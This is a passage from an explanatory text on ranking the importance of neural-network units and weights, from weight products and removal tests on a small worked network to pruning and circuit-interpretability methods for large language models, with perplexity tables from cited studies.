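| Size of incoming weights | $\sum_i \lvert w_{ih}\rvert$ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of output weight | $\lvert v_h\rvert$ | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight product | $\lvert v_h\rvert\sum_i \lvert w_{ih}\rvert$ | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean activation | $E[a_h]$ | 0 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Mean contribution | $\lvert v_h\rvert\,E[a_h]$ | 0 | 2.25 | 5 |
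| Mean squared change, set to zero | $v_h^2\,E[a_h^2]$ | 0 | 13.5 | 28 |
| Mean squared change, fixed at the mean | $v_h^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_h)$ | 0 | 8.4 | 3 |

Every score that uses only weights puts the $x_1$ unit first, although its bias of −100 keeps its output at zero on all these data. Mean activation correctly puts it last, but rescaling a ReLU unit changes its mean activation without changing any prediction. For example, rescaling could cut the $x_3$ unit's mean activation from 5 to 0.05. Rescaling also changes the scores that use the incoming or output weights separately, but not the weight product, the contribution or the two removal scores.

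A very active unit can also matter little if its output weight is tiny. In one version of the gas network, for example, the hot water unit has an output weight of 0.0004.

Other units can also cancel an active unit's contribution. Suppose we replace the $x_3$ unit with two copies whose output weights are 50 and −49. Together they do exactly what the single unit did. Their mean contributions are 250 and −245, so setting either copy to zero changes the average prediction by about 250, while setting both to zero changes it by only 5. A test that removes one unit at a time would rank both copies far above every other unit in the network.

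### Setting a unit to zero or to its mean

The two removal tests in the table disagree about which unit matters most. Setting units to zero puts the $x_3$ unit first, while fixing them at their means puts it behind both $x_2$ units. The two scores differ by a single term:

$$v_h^2\,E[a_h^2] = v_h^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_h) + v_h^2\,E[a_h]^2.$$

The last term accounts for 25 of the 28 for the $x_3$ unit, but only about 5 of the 13.5 for each $x_2$ unit. The $x_3$ unit mostly adds a constant 5 to the output, which a larger output bias could do instead. Fixing a unit at its mean is therefore the better test of how much information it carries about the example, while setting it to zero is the better test if we plan to delete the unit and change nothing else.

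Neither test gives scores that we can safely add up. Fixing one $x_2$ unit at its mean causes a mean squared change of 8.4, but fixing both causes only 6.75. The two units are never on together, so when one is above its mean the other is below, and the errors partly offset each other.

Retraining changes the answer again. If we delete one of the $x_2$ units or the $x_3$ unit, training can make the silent $x_1$ unit replace it. We can therefore remove any one of the four units and retrain without losing accuracy.

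### Finding units that do the same job

In the 1990s Tamás Gedeon, a computer scientist, looked for redundant units by comparing their behaviour. He listed each unit's activations on all the training examples and treated the list as a vector. If the angle between two units' vectors is small, say 15° or less, the units do nearly the same job and one can be removed.

Comparing units' weights would take less computation than comparing their behaviour, because it doesn't require running the network. Gedeon (1995), in *Indicators of hidden neuron functionality*, tried this on an image-compression network, removing units step by step, and concluded that the weight matrix was not sufficient to distinguish what the units did. The difficulty is essentially that deciding from the weights whether two units compute the same function is computationally intractable.

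With the gas network's inputs, comparing hidden units by their incoming weights can understate or overstate how similarly the units behave. The units $\mathrm{ReLU}(16 - x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(16 - x_2)$ have incoming weights at right angles, since each takes its input from a different thermometer. But the thermometers always give the same reading, so the units have identical activations every day. The units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 16)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 40)$ have identical incoming weights, but in a town that never gets hotter than 40 °C the second unit always outputs zero.

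Gedeon then applied the same ideas to inputs. *Indicators of input contributions* (1996) uses the weight matrix to rank the inputs of a network that predicts forest types from satellite and terrain data, and removes randomly selected inputs as a check. In a second 1996 paper with the same main title, Gedeon examined what each input contributes to the network's function, and argued that an input with minor but unique information is more significant than one with a larger contribution that another input duplicates. *Data mining of inputs* (1997) combines the two lines of work and adds a comparison with sensitivity analysis, which measures how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs.

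In the gas network with standardised inputs, the connection weights method ranks the number of people last, although it is the only input that the others cannot replace.

### Removing weights from language models

Engineers now test importance scores at a much larger scale when they prune language models by setting a share of the weights to zero to save memory and computation. They usually measure the damage by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing between six equally likely ones.

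Most of these experiments remove single weights instead of whole units. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. According to *Effective Model Pruning* (2025), this simple rule stayed competitive in earlier networks, even with methods dating from 1989 that estimate how much each removal would increase the error.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the size of the activation it receives:

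$$S_{jh} = |w_{jh}|\,\lVert a_j\rVert_2.$$

Here $w_{jh}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $h$, and $\lVert a_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of unit $j$'s squared activations over a small set of texts called the calibration data. A weight of 0.1 that receives activations of about 100 changes the next unit's sum by about 10, while a weight of 1 that receives activations of about 1 changes it by about 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight because it is smaller, even though it has the larger effect. Such differences are common in language models with more than about 6 billion parameters, where a few activations are around 100 times larger than typical ones.

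The table gives perplexities after removing half the weights, with no retraining. SparseGPT is a slower method that also accounts for correlations between activations and adjusts the remaining weights.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 | 6.21 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
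| LLaMA-2 13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.56 | 5.63 |

Wanda does much better than magnitude pruning on the two smaller LLaMA models, and the gap is narrower on the other two. The gap widens again when more weights are removed. For LLaMA-2 13B, *AWP* (2025) lists perplexities for magnitude pruning of 6.37 with 50% of the weights removed, 11.23 with 60% and about 50,000 with 80%.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain the order of the three methods by what each one minimises. If we remove a set $R$ of the weights into one unit, the mean squared change in that unit's weighted sum is

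$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in R} w_j a_j\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{j\in R} w_j^2\,E[a_j^2] + \sum_{\substack{j,k\in R\\ j\ne k}} w_j w_k\,E[a_j a_k].$$

Magnitude pruning minimises only $\sum w_j^2$, which gives the smallest change if all the incoming activations have the same average size and the average product of any two is zero. ReLU activations are never negative, so the second condition holds only if no two units are ever on together. Wanda minimises the first sum on the right, and SparseGPT approximately minimises the whole expression. The last sum, which accounts for cancellation, is large and negative for the two copies with output weights of 50 and −49, so a method that leaves it out would keep both.

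### How much of the difference is scale

Much of the damage from magnitude pruning in LLaMA 7B comes from comparing weights that aren't on the same scale. Sun and colleagues normally compared magnitudes across a whole layer. Comparing only weights that leave the same unit lowered perplexity from 17.29 to 8.86, which closes more than four-fifths of the gap to Wanda without using any data.

Weights that leave the same unit all multiply the same activation, so its size doesn't affect their order. If weights are compared only within each such group, Wanda removes exactly the same weights as ranking by weight size alone, so it also gets 8.86. But this rule removes the same share of weights from every unit, so it doesn't rank the units themselves. Comparing units also requires knowing how large their activations are, just as comparing inputs in Celsius and Fahrenheit requires knowing how large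 their values are.

This takes very little data. With a single text for calibration, Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA 7B was 7.66, close to the 7.26 it reached with 128 texts. The choice of texts can matter more than their number. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which the choice of calibration data substantially affected the pruned model, especially when few weights remained.

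Wanda still measures only the change in the next unit's sum, not how that change affects the network's output. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients from a larger block of the network, and *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that its perplexities are up to 32% better than Wanda's. But Wanda++ also adjusts the weights to reduce the damage from pruning, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the gradients.

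### Removing whole units

Removing whole units is closer to the ranking in the worked network, and here it matters a great deal whether a removed unit is set to zero or to its mean. FLAP, the method in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), scores a unit by the variance of its activation times the sum of its squared output weights. With a single output, this is the score in the last row of the worked network's table. When FLAP removes a unit, it adds the unit's mean contribution to the next layer's biases, which fixes the unit at its mean.

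In these tests, removing 20% of LLaMA 7B raised its perplexity from 12.62 to 14.62 with FLAP, 19.77 with a method that uses gradients and 22.12 with a version of Wanda for whole units. Removing 50% raised it to 31.80, 112.44 and 366.43, respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FLAP's score, because FLAP differs from the other methods in several ways, including that it also sets how much to remove from each layer.

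Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, ran FLAP with and without the correction to the biases on two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Share removed | LLaMA, zero | LLaMA, mean | Vicuna, zero | Vicuna, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.52 | 7.11 | 9.50 | 9.04 |
| 30% | 9.87 | 8.61 | 12.72 | 11.38 |
| 50% | 29.43 | 16.03 | 36.86 | 22.45 |

At 50%, supplying the mean nearly halves LLaMA's perplexity. Much of what the removed units contributed was therefore constant, like the 5 that the $x_3$ unit adds to the output. In 2026, *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* combined the same score and correction with calibration texts from several domains and repeated rounds of pruning.

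Kara laouar and colleagues also compared scores directly by removing 40% of Vicuna without repairing it. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 16.12 with weight × activation and 17.14 when the product also included the gradient of the prediction error. Their own score, the geometric mean of these two scores, gave 15.83. The gradient helped a little, but only when the two scores were combined.

How many units were removed from each layer mattered more. With 40% of LLaMA removed, taking the same share from every layer gave a perplexity of 22.11. Using the scores to set each layer's share, after putting them on a common scale within each layer, gave 13.84. As with single weights, part of the problem is making the scores comparable.

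### When weight magnitude does well

Magnitude pruning does much better if engineers adjust the remaining weights afterwards. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, removed two of every four consecutive weights from models with up to 72 billion parameters. They then repaired each model one block at a time, by training the remaining weights to reproduce the original model's activations. The table gives perplexities before and after the repair:

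| Model | Magnitude, before | Wanda, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 21,018 | 65.86 | 31.35 | 20.48 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 7.37 | 7.71 | 7.04 | 6.22 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 38.34 | 37.52 | 6.31 | 6.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 226.30 | 5.99 | 5.93 | 5.86 |

On the 32B model, magnitude is slightly ahead of Wanda and ahead of SparseGPT, at 6.71. On the 72B model, a gap of 220 shrinks to less than 0.1. Wagner and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of more elaborate scores comes from making up for the missing repair.

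Magnitude also beat Wanda on LLaMA-2 13B before any repair. That result is less certain, because Sun and colleagues found the two nearly tied in the same setting, with perplexities of 8.33 for magnitude and 8.27 for Wanda. Wanda's perplexity on the 32B model before repair also differed widely between two of Wagner and colleagues' experiments. It was 37.52 with 256 calibration texts and 8.00 with 1,024.

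Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, write that Wanda consistently outperformed magnitude, but magnitude did better in their results for one model, Gemma 3 1B. With 20% of the weights removed, perplexity was 93.8 for magnitude and 286 for Wanda, and with 30% removed it was 333 and 822. The comparison may have favoured magnitude, because they applied one threshold to the whole network for magnitude but made Wanda remove the same share of weights from every row of each matrix. On Llama 3.2 1B with half the weights removed, Wanda did far better, with a perplexity of 53.1 against 2,583 for magnitude.

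### From pruning to explanation

When two scores are used to remove the same number of weights and the model is not repaired afterwards, the score that does less damage is better at finding a set of weights that can be removed together with little change to the predictions. This comparison is evidence about the movement question, and on most models it favours scores that use activations. It is weaker evidence about the order of the weights within the set, or about what any of them do.

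Tests run after engineers repair the model show what it can do without, which is the accuracy question. Before the repair, the 72B model had a perplexity of 5.99 with Wanda and 226.30 with magnitude, so the two methods must have removed quite different weights. After the repair, both versions predicted about equally well, so many of the weights that one method kept were dispensable, like either one of the two thermometers. Anyone who took the surviving weights as an explanation of the model would get a different explanation from each method.

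The ranking also depends on the choice of test. When An and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA 7B with their version of Wanda for whole units, its perplexity rose by 75%, but it did better than the original model on a set of common-sense questions. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) had a language model grade a reasoning model's written solutions to competition mathematics problems. After Wanda removed 20% of its weights, the reasoning model's score rose from 2.50 to 2.63. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the removed weights would count as worthless or slightly harmful in a ranking based on that test, and might not in one based on perplexity.

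Pruning can also change a model internally in ways that don't show in its predictions. Researchers often study language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many learned features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. Gupte and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on original models to the pruned versions. Magnitude pruning disrupted the features most, as their formula would suggest, and the middle layers were the most sensitive with every method.

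Borobia and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for features that matched those of the original. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of the weights removed, 67% of the features survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning, although magnitude pruning gave better perplexity. They then switched off individual features in the original model, comparing the 100 that survived best with the 100 that survived worst. Both groups had about the same effect on the model's predictions, so how well a feature survived pruning did not indicate how important it was.

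Pruning a network doesn't necessarily make it simpler to understand either. Zhang pruned image classifiers and compared their circuits with those of the original model. A circuit is a small set of nodes, such as hidden units and attention heads (groups of units that pass information between parts of the image), that can reproduce the model's decisions about one class when every other node is fixed at its mean activation. In the original model, circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. They were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger after pruning with Wanda and retraining, and 2.12 points larger after magnitude pruning. The pruned models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Training a model with few weights from the start may work better. Zhang cites small language models trained this way whose circuits had about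 one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models.

Zhang also removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then put back some of those that had belonged to one class's circuit in the original model. This undid most of the damage to that class, far more than putting back about as many other weights, including weights from other classes' circuits and weights in the same layers with similar pruning scores. Two weights with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in how much a particular decision depends on them.

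## Multiplied weights inside language models

A removal test on a language model covers only the texts it is run on. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a feature that is active on Polish surnames. Suppose a test on one prompt shows that this feature switches on another feature in a later layer. We still don't know whether English surnames would also switch on the later feature, or whether on some prompts the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one isn't. Testing more prompts helps, but nobody can test every prompt a model might receive. The weights are the same for every prompt, so some researchers have gone back to multiplying weights, hoping to find a description that holds for all of them.

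### The virtual weight between two features

A hidden unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for learned features that are easier to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues find them with a transcoder, a network with one wide hidden layer that is trained to imitate one of the model's layers while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. Each of the transcoder's hidden units is a feature. Its incoming weights form its input direction, and its outgoing weights form its output direction.

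The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads the list and adds its own output to it. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output direction $d_i$, it adds $a_i d_i$ to the stream. A later feature $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its input direction $e_j$, so the part of its weighted sum that comes directly from feature $i$ is

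$$e_j\cdot(a_i\,d_i) = a_i\,V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij} = d_i\cdot e_j = \sum_k d_{ik}\,e_{jk}.$$

The number $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight between the two features. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the activation $a_i$ depends on the prompt but the virtual weight does not.

This is the connection weights formula again, with the numbers in the stream in place of hidden units. Those numbers have no activation function, so the slopes that the formula usually leaves out are all exactly 1. (Most models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which multiplies all the contributions to a feature by the same factor.)

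The slope problem also arises at feature $j$, where a contribution to the weighted sum has no effect if the activation function keeps the feature at zero anyway. The virtual weight covers only the direct route between two features. Another route runs through attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. The strength of that route depends on how strongly the head attends to each token of the prompt.

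### A large weight with no effect

A language model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Most pairs of features therefore have a non-zero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful. Researchers call the useless weights "interference weights".

Take a stream with only two numbers and a later feature that predicts chess moves. It has the input direction (1, 1), no bias and a ReLU activation function. Three earlier features write to the stream, and chess articles and Hebrew texts never mix:

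| Earlier feature | Output direction | Activation | Virtual weight | If we delete the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (2, 0) | 1.5 in chess articles | 2 | the chess-move feature stays off in chess articles |
| Hebrew | (0, 3) | 1 in Hebrew texts | 3 | nothing changes |
| Non-Latin script | (−1, 0) | 4 in Hebrew texts | −1 | the chess-move feature comes on in Hebrew texts |

In a chess article, the stream contains (3, 0) and the chess-move feature has an activation of 3. In a Hebrew text, the stream contains (−4, 3), the weighted sum is −1, and the chess-move feature is off. The Hebrew feature and the chess-move feature are therefore never active together, although the largest virtual weight connects them. Ranking by virtual weight has the same flaw as the connection weights method in the worked network, where the top-ranked input was one whose hidden unit was always off.

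### Correcting for joint activity

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran into this problem when its researchers tried to describe a model's features for all prompts at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, propose multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Their simpler score averages the contribution of feature $i$ over all tokens, counting only those on which feature $j$ is active:

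$$A_{ij} = E\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

The other version gives more influence to tokens on which feature $j$ is strongly active:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{E[a_i\,a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

In the chess example, $T_{ij}$ is 1.5 × 2 = 3 for the chess feature and correctly zero for the Hebrew feature. But it is also zero for the non-Latin feature, even though that feature keeps the chess-move feature off in Hebrew texts. A feature that successfully suppresses another is never active at the same time as the feature it suppresses, so a correction for joint activity will miss it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't handle inhibition well.

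They tried the correction on an 18-layer model, using a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense, and they still included two sensible ones from the original list, a similar game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also rose to the top, so the activity statistics determined much of the new order.

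In a larger sample of 1,000 features, some pairs were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected such pairs. Some of these connections may matter on rarer texts, but a rule that keeps only the largest weights would still keep many that have no effect on ordinary text.

Restricting the analysis to addition worked better. Ameisen and colleagues gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. They used this data only to choose the features, not to correct the weights. Most of the remaining virtual weights were easy to interpret. Features for the two numbers fed features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which fed features for sums ending in 5.

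Removal tests support this account for individual sums. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6" in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But those predictions also used each prompt's activations and attention, so the result is weak evidence about virtual weights on their own. For the game-name feature, the only evidence is that the corrected list looks more sensible to a human reader.

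### Weights that make predictions worse

A list that looks sensible could still leave out connections that the model uses in unexpected ways. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, therefore studied small networks whose useful connections were known. One network had to copy 100 features through a stream of 20 numbers. Copying required only a connection from each feature to itself, but training also produced many connections between different features.

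They then trained a second network from another random start, stopping both before training had finished. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Averaging over many networks would therefore reduce the interference, much as averaging 50 networks reduced the random variation in the bus survey. Doing this for a language model would require training the whole model repeatedly and working out which features correspond across the trained models.

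In a more complicated network, which compressed 128 features into 16 numbers, the useful and useless weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits for all inputs.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) later found interference in a trained language model. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, but about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

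One of the model's tasks is to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct route from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse. The model still completes the word correctly because the other routes give "utions" a low score, and all of them give the correct token, "E", a fairly high one.

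Turner and colleagues measure two things for each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the predicted probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions become when they remove it. These correspond to our movement and accuracy questions, without retraining. They estimate effectiveness as

$$F = \tfrac12\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(c)\big],$$

where $c$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. For a virtual weight $V$ from a feature with activation $a$ to a single output token with probability $p$, this becomes

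$$F = \tfrac12\,V^2\,E\big[a^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the token's probability with respect to its score, so the correction restores the kind of slope that weight products leave out. After "IN", the probability of "utions" is almost zero, so the slope is too. Its weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and both follow "IN" in capitalised words.

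Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest ones promote Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, and removing them makes the predictions worse. But for a feature active on line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. The position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects nearly cancel and leave roughly a constant. The weights that matter are the large negative ones from spaces and tabs, which prevent the feature from responding to those characters.

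Removing the least effective 70% of all the virtual weights raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. At every level of removal, choosing weights by effectiveness worked far better than choosing them by size. But the remaining model was still complex. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half were helpful on average, which would mean well over 100 million helpful weights in a network with 2.9 million parameters. Many of these help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness.

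They estimated effectiveness from 537 million tokens of text. Measuring helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation, even in this tiny model. They conclude that better filtering won't be enough and that researchers need a better choice of features.

### Describing features from their weights

Describing what one feature responds to is easier than mapping a whole model. Each token starts as a vector, and the dot product of that vector with a feature's input direction shows how strongly the token directly activates the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of Eastern European surnames.

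They also tested whether they could identify a feature without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in the ninth layer, the strongest connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons between academic citations, and confirmed this by checking the texts. But they had used the feature's activations on selected prompts, with the words hidden, to decide which connections to follow, so they didn't identify it from the weights alone.

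Another study examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The most relevant features in one layer had their strongest weight-based connections, through one attention head, to features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance.

A removal test gave mixed support. With fewer than 24 features left in the layer's transcoder, the model did better on the task than with the same number of the layer's original hidden units, but adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the features by how much their activations varied across the prompts, so the test doesn't show whether ranking them by weights would have worked better.

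*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method that automates the description of features. For each feature, WeightLens collects tokens whose weight-based scores are far above the feature's average, along with tokens that describe strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the model on these candidates and keeps only those that activate the feature. This last step is essential because an unusually large weight can still be interference.

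The method writes its descriptions without a collection of texts, although training the transcoders required one. It produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to judge the descriptions. WeightLens's descriptions were at least as clear as those based on the texts that activate a feature most, but the features were more often active on things the descriptions didn't mention. We would expect this if WeightLens finds a feature's direct triggers but misses those that depend on context. The researchers also changed individual features to see whether the model's output moved in the direction the description implied. The effects were small for all the methods, perhaps because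 other features can have the same effect, so this test neither confirms the weight-based descriptions nor favours the alternatives.

### Layers whose weights give the exact function

A different approach is to build the model so that its weights are easier to interpret. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs and applies no activation function. If $w_{ih}$ and $r_{ih}$ are the weights in the two sums and $v_h$ is the output weight, the output without biases is

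$$y = \sum_h v_h\Big(\sum_i w_{ih}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j r_{jh}x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad Q_{ij} = \sum_h v_h\,w_{ih}\,r_{jh}.$$

Each $Q_{ij}$ is a weight product for a pair of inputs. These products describe the layer exactly, on any data. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, simplify the description further by rewriting it as a sum of squares:

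$$y = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(q_m\cdot x)^2.$$

The directions $q_m$ are the eigenvectors of the matrix of pairwise weights (after averaging each $Q_{ij}$ with $Q_{ji}$), and the $\lambda_m$ are its eigenvalues. Often only a few eigenvalues are large, so a few directions describe most of what the layer does.

For example, let $x_1$ be a feature for "not" and $x_2$ a feature for negative words such as "bad". An output that should be active only when both are present could be

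$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The two squares cancel when only one feature is present, and only the first remains when both are present at equal strength. Pearce and colleagues found a similar structure in a six-layer language model, where an output feature promotes positive words after a negation. The feature has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. An approximation using the two corresponding directions had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only the cases where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, but most features in their three language models had correlations above 0.75 with a two-direction approximation when only active cases were counted.

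Unlike those correlations, tests on a classifier of handwritten digits measured the effect of removing directions. Pearce and colleagues kept only a handful of directions per digit, and accuracy barely fell. They also used the weights alone to design patterns that made the classifier misread digits when added to the images. These patterns caused considerably more errors than shuffled versions did, which shows that the directions influence the output.

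For a small classifier, the method needs no data after training. In deeper language models, it relies on features that sparse autoencoders learn from text. It also works only in models with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that these models perform slightly worse than ordinary ones when trained on the same amount of data, and equally well when trained for the same amount of time.

Knowing the exact function is still not enough to rank its inputs, because one input's effect can depend on another's value. For example, the gradient of $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the "not" feature ($x_1$) has no effect on texts without negative words ($x_2 = 0$).

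### Splitting a model's weights into parts

All the methods described so far start from features, whereas parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts that each do one job. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

The difficulty is that the same weights can be split in many ways. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first method of this kind, notes that parts can add up to the original weights and still have nothing to do with how the network works. For example,

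$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only one input is non-zero at a time, the first split needs one part per example and the second needs both. If the two inputs always have equal values, the first split needs both parts and the second needs one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore requires that the network use as few parts as possible on each training example. This makes the input distribution part of the definition, so the method needs data.

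*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part reads one direction and writes another. The method found about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

Bushnaq and colleagues' analysis of attention shows that multiplied weights can be trusted when the parts they connect are almost always in use. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine how much to attend to each one. Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied the weights of the query parts by those of the key parts, and used data to determine each part's usual sign. One pair had a strong connection at short distances, which suggested that it directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced that attention.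 Both parts of this pair matter on more than 96% of tokens.

Another query part is active on most forms of the verb "to be" and has a strong connection to a key part for the word "it". This query part mostly matters after "it", "there" or "here", and rarely after "he" or "they", because the connection has no effect without a matching key.

The same study also shows how removal tests can mislead. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for small sets of parts that could make this prediction, then removed the others in two ways. They either took them out completely or searched for the partial removals that did the most damage:

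| Parts kept | Probability of "her", others removed completely | Probability of "her", most damaging partial removal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts seem to explain the prediction, and even do better than the full model, when all the other parts are removed. Some of those other parts promote different words and others suppress those words, so removing both kinds together hides their influence. Similarly, removing both of the hidden units with output weights of 50 and −49 did far less damage than removing one. The most damaging partial removal may be a combination that never occurs in normal use, so a good explanation needn't pass every such test. But a fall from 0.895 to almost zero means that the six parts are far from a full explanation.

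The same attention parts can also look essential or useless in a removal test, depending on which version of the model they are removed from. When the model has to close an angle bracket, removing a few attention parts from the full model lowers the probability of the correct symbol from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same parts after stripping the model down to the 158 parts that seemed relevant leaves the probability at almost 1.
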